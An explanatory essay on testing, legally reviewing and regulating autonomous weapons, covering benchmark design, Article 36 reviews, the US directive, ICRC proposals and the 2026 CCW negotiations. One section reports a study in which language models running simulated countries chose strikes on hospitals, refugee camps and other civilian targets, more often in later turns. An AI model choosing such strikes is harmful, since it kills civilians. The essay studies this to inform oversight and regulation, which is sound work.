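Each trial also needs a known correct answer. Testers know whether they parked a tank or a tractor in the field, but they have no such answer for whether a strike that would destroy a valuable target and kill two civilians is proportionate, because even experts disagree widely about proportionality.

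### Measuring the difficulty of a scene

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, created a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons. DARPA's announcement described the programme's aims and did not report any findings.

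Rating the difficulty of each test scene would make scores easier to interpret. A weapon that handles 99 of 100 scenes correctly may have been tested only on easy ones, such as a lone tank in a desert. With ratings, a reviewer could see at what difficulty the errors began and limit the weapon to easier scenes.

One way to rate a scene's difficulty is to ask a panel of officers whether they would fire. If all 20 would hold fire, the scene is easy and the machine should hold fire too. If they split 11 to 9, the scene is difficult, and matching the majority does not show that the machine's choice is right. Such scenes are more useful for finding where a person should decide than for scoring a machine.

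Scenes that are easy for officers to judge can be hard for machines. Any officer would know to spare a wounded soldier lying half under a blanket, but image-recognition software might not identify him as a person. A benchmark therefore needs to rate the difficulty of the moral judgement separately from the difficulty of recognition. Otherwise it will be used to certify weapons for scenes that are easy only for people.

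### Language models choosing targets

Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in October 2025, tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. These are general-purpose language models of the kind armed forces are considering for planning, not weapon software. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

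Each simulation had six invented countries, all controlled by the same model, in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions. Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

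| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Such strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 in strikes on civilian targets is statistically significant, but the differences in dual-use strikes are not. Region had little effect on how often models chose civilian targets.

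Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on three real attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average figure was 17.6 for the strikes Gemini-2.5 chose and 28.4 for those LLaMA-3.1 chose. Across the models, the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test with only one question per model would not have shown this increase.

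The strikes on civilian targets are worrying because the menu named the targets, so a model that chose "refugee camp" had not mistaken it for a barracks. A weapon in the field would misidentify some targets as well as making bad choices like these.

But the average casualty figure is a poor measure of restraint, because it can fall when a model does more harm. A model that strikes only a railway station with a casualty figure of 30 has an average of 30. If it also strikes four bridges, its average falls to 10 while its total rises to 50. Dual-use strikes are also hard to interpret, since some would be lawful, and the fixed casualty figures ignore warnings and the time of day.

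The benchmark is not meant to predict how models adapted for military use would behave, and newer models have replaced all three that were tested. Its method is still useful for comparing models. But even a model that never struck a civilian target in 30 simulations could do so in up to 9.5% of further ones, so the benchmark is more useful for finding models that strike civilian targets than for showing that a model will not.

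### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It prescribes no procedure, and countries do not have to publish their conclusions. For an autonomous weapon, reviewers would need to answer questions like these:

| Question | Evidence |
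|---|---|
| Does a treaty or customary rule ban this type of weapon? | Design documents; list of munitions |
| Does it normally cause unnecessary suffering? | Data on wounds |
| Can users direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects? | Error rates for each type of scene; accuracy of its strikes |
| Can users apply discrimination, proportionality and precautions when they use it as expected? | Target profiles; trials with surrendering and wounded people; means of stopping an attack |
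| Where do these answers hold? | Weather, terrain and traffic in the trials |

The ICRC says reviewers must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful when used in the normal or expected manner and circumstances. To judge this, they must be able to understand, predict and explain what the weapon does. A high test score is weaker evidence for a system nobody can explain than for a readable set of rules, because reviewers cannot tell which untested scenes might cause the unexplained system to make an error.

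Suppose a drone is designed to attack armoured vehicles, and its makers report that it raised no false alarms in 3,000 test passes by different civilian vehicles, all in daylight on open ground. The reviewers could approve it only for those conditions. If they find that nobody tested it against vehicles carrying wounded soldiers, they might withhold approval until someone does. The approval should list conditions that the weapon's software can enforce.

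Reviewers need many difficult scenarios. According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, the UN research institute UNIDIR has compiled realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with legal questions. Diplomats worked through some of them in Geneva in August and September 2026. UNODA also lists a briefing on a report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, which treats procurement as the stage when buyers specify requirements and carry out legal reviews. If a buyer writes the right tests into the contract, reviewers will have the results when they need them.

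### Updates and learning

Suppose the drone's makers release an update that recognises camouflaged tanks. The 3,000 clean passes are evidence only about the old version. Running the new version on recordings of those passes takes little effort and may reveal new faults, but it proves little if the developers trained the new version on the same recordings. To establish a limit of 0.1% for the new version, the testers need about 3,000 fresh passes.

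The ICRC holds that countries must conduct a new review if a modification changes a weapon's function or effects. This includes changes from machine learning that affect how the weapon selects or engages targets. The camouflage update would require a new review, but correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would not.

Small updates can add up to a large change even if none of them seems to need a review on its own. If each of 20 updates raises the false-alarm rate by 0.05 percentage points, the rate goes from 0.1% to 1.1%, eleven times the approved figure. Reviewers should therefore compare each new version with the last one they approved, rather than with the previous version.

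A weapon that keeps learning during a mission is harder to review because it may need a new legal review while it is in the air. The simplest solution is to freeze its target selection and engagement functions before every mission and let it record data for later training. The ICRC warns that a weapon whose functioning changes after activation may be indiscriminate by nature if users cannot predict its effects.

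An approval can also stop being valid even if the software stays the same. If the drone moves to a country where farmers drive retired army lorries, its error rate may rise, so it needs new trials there.

Governments have not agreed on when a modified weapon needs another review. In the United Nations transcript of a September 2026 meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, both the United States and France call this unfinished work. Another United Nations transcript shows that a few days earlier Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, said each country should conduct reviews according to its own obligations. Two countries could therefore buy the same weapon, install the same update and reach different conclusions about whether it needs another legal review.

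### The American directive

The United States is also not a party to the Protocol, but its Department of Defense has an internal rule, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve every attack. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or set a minimum accuracy.

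It does require realistic testing and a legal review. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks without selecting people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it if there is an urgent military need. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work.

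The weapon must also complete its attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input. A programmer can apply this requirement more easily than the "appropriate" standard, which officials have to interpret for each weapon. The directive is department policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

### Allowing the weapon in less of the world

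A designer who cannot describe a whole city well enough can restrict where, when and how the weapon operates. The constraint might be:

- Permitted(s, attack x) → Type(x) is on the approved list ∧ x is inside the zone ∧ the mission has not expired ∧ the weapon has made fewer than N attacks

Suppose five civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour, and the weapon wrongly selects 0.1% of them. Multiplying traffic, area, time and error rate gives the expected number of mistakes. The last column shows the result if dust raises the error rate to 5%.

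| Mission | Civilian vehicles met | Mistakes at 0.1% | Mistakes at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for 10 hours | 5,000 | 5 | 250 |
| 10 km² for 1 hour | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 10 km² for 1 hour, at most two attacks | 50 | 0.05 | at most 2 |

The limits depend on different parts of the weapon. The approved list of target types works only if the software recognises those types. The zone works only if the weapon can determine its position, and an enemy can disrupt this by jamming satellite signals. The expiry time and the cap on attacks need little more than a clock and a counter, so they still work when the recognition software fails. But the cap does not make any single attack more accurate. If most flagged vehicles are civilian, both permitted attacks may hit civilians.

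Splitting one large mission into small ones does not by itself reduce mistakes. If a force covers the same 100 square kilometres with ten zones and restarts the weapon in each zone every hour for ten hours, the weapon still encounters the same 5,000 vehicles and makes five mistakes on average. The limits help if someone checks fresh information before each restart and cancels missions that have become dangerous, but automatic restarts would remove that benefit.

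Keeping civilians out of the area is the most effective limit, because the weapon cannot mistakenly attack civilians who are not there, whatever its error rate. But someone has to confirm that the area is clear of civilians and keep it clear. Barriers can keep civilians out of the area around a base, but not out of a desert that herders cross with the seasons.

Earlier treaties have used similar limits. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines added fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines could remain active. In 1997, most countries, including most of those that had written the protocol, decided that these limits were not enough for mines triggered by people and banned such mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other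 conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. The ICRC presents these rules as models for autonomous weapons, but the landmine treaties are also a warning that countries may soon find such limits inadequate.

In its 2025 position paper, the ICRC proposes to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would permit others only against objects that are military by nature, only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and only with limits on area, duration and the number of attacks. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, as far as feasible. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself.

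These limits are close to current practice, since the ICRC reports that many autonomous weapons are fixed in place and that human operators supervise almost all of them in real time. But read literally, the limits could stop a city from using automatic missile defences, because civilians live below the point of interception. They would also rule out using an autonomous weapon in a town even if it caused less harm than the artillery a commander would otherwise use. The ICRC's strongest answer is that the user cannot know what the weapon will strike, so they can check every possible strike in advance only if there are few.

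### The text of September 2026

Diplomats have discussed such limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts met for a total of 30 days from 2024 to 2026 to draft "elements of an instrument". The group adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists them as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

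The chair's summary describes five main parts:

- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons
- a statement that IHL applies, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement of control and human judgement
- measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life
- measures on responsibility and accountability

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, contains a characterisation that closely resembles the standard definition of an autonomous weapon. Before the group adopted its final version, the chair recorded that delegates should judge a system by what it can do, not by its purpose or main function. A gun with an automatic mode would therefore fall under the characterisation even if its designers expected crews to aim it by hand.

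The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a particular group that the attackers have identified. A weapon sent against one identified formation of tanks may fall outside the characterisation, but a weapon told to attack any tank in a valley falls inside it. A programmer would represent the formation as a fixed list of objects and the category as a test that any new arrival might pass, even one that is not a tank, such as a tractor.

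The final text is weaker than the July draft. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published that August, the ICRC had urged governments to keep the draft's requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It also wanted to add a ban on weapons that people trigger, and a restriction to objects that are military by nature, which had appeared in earlier drafts. It still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

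According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), delegates removed all four requirements, along with references to ethics and to design and development. They also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to IHL. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening to countries including Russia and the United States. Another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows why the chair deleted one paragraph. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair thought "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted losing the paragraph's provisions on manufacturing and other matters.

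The chair says the final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. For testing, this is a lower standard than reliability. If a weapon wrongly attacks one vehicle in ten, and does so consistently across trials, people can understand its effects, but it is unreliable. It might still violate the general prohibitions, but unreliability would not be a fault in itself under the text.

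### A mandate to "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on Saturday, 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews reports that the group of experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

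The United States praised the September text, especially its characterisation of the weapons and its paragraphs on human judgement. At the preparatory meeting that month, it asked for a multi-year mandate, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how countries apply the law. It wanted the group to work out in more detail how existing law applies. According to news reports, it opposed binding rules at the conference.

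Russia argues that existing law fully covers these weapons and that nobody has given a convincing reason for new restrictions. It accepts that human control is important for compliance but wants each country to decide how to exercise it. It also says the weapons can reduce the harm that IHL is meant to prevent. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents of binding rules, and reports that Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week.

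India does not want rules to impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and points out that countries face different security threats. Türkiye said the September text should not become the basis for a binding instrument, and it reads "must" in that text as referring to duties each country already has.

Supporters of a treaty reply that countries disagree about what those duties are. Austria warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and said another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining disputes. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept one that combines binding and non-binding parts.

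The number of supporting countries depends on what they are asked to support. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. A month earlier, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 66 parties. The News International reports that in November nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty. The ICRC cites 163 countries that supported a General Assembly committee's October resolution, which called for negotiations on an instrument. This demand is broader because an instrument need not be binding.

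Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). With Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, it had asked for a one-year negotiating mandate. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the three groups warn that the weapons may become entrenched in military practice before any rules exist. Human Rights Watch blames years of stalemate largely on countries that exploit the consensus rule, which lets any one country block a decision. Yeni Şafak reports that after the conference, Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", and Human Rights Watch said it lacked the steps needed to adopt new rules.

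The ICRC supports the argument for acting quickly with the example of blinding lasers, which countries banned before anyone had fielded them. The comparison is only partly convincing, because armed forces did not yet rely on blinding lasers, whereas they already use automatic missile defences and some loitering munitions, which wait over an area until they find a target. The comparison is more convincing for weapons that target people, because fewer forces depend on them.

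Supporters could also write a treaty outside the CCW, where no opponent could veto it. Russia and South Africa argue against moving the talks, although South Africa wants negotiations. Most countries banned anti-personnel landmines through a separate treaty, and the number of victims has fallen greatly since. But the ICRC acknowledges that military powers have been reluctant to give up the mines before their potential adversaries do. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter than anything the CCW produces, but it might not bind the countries developing the most advanced ones.
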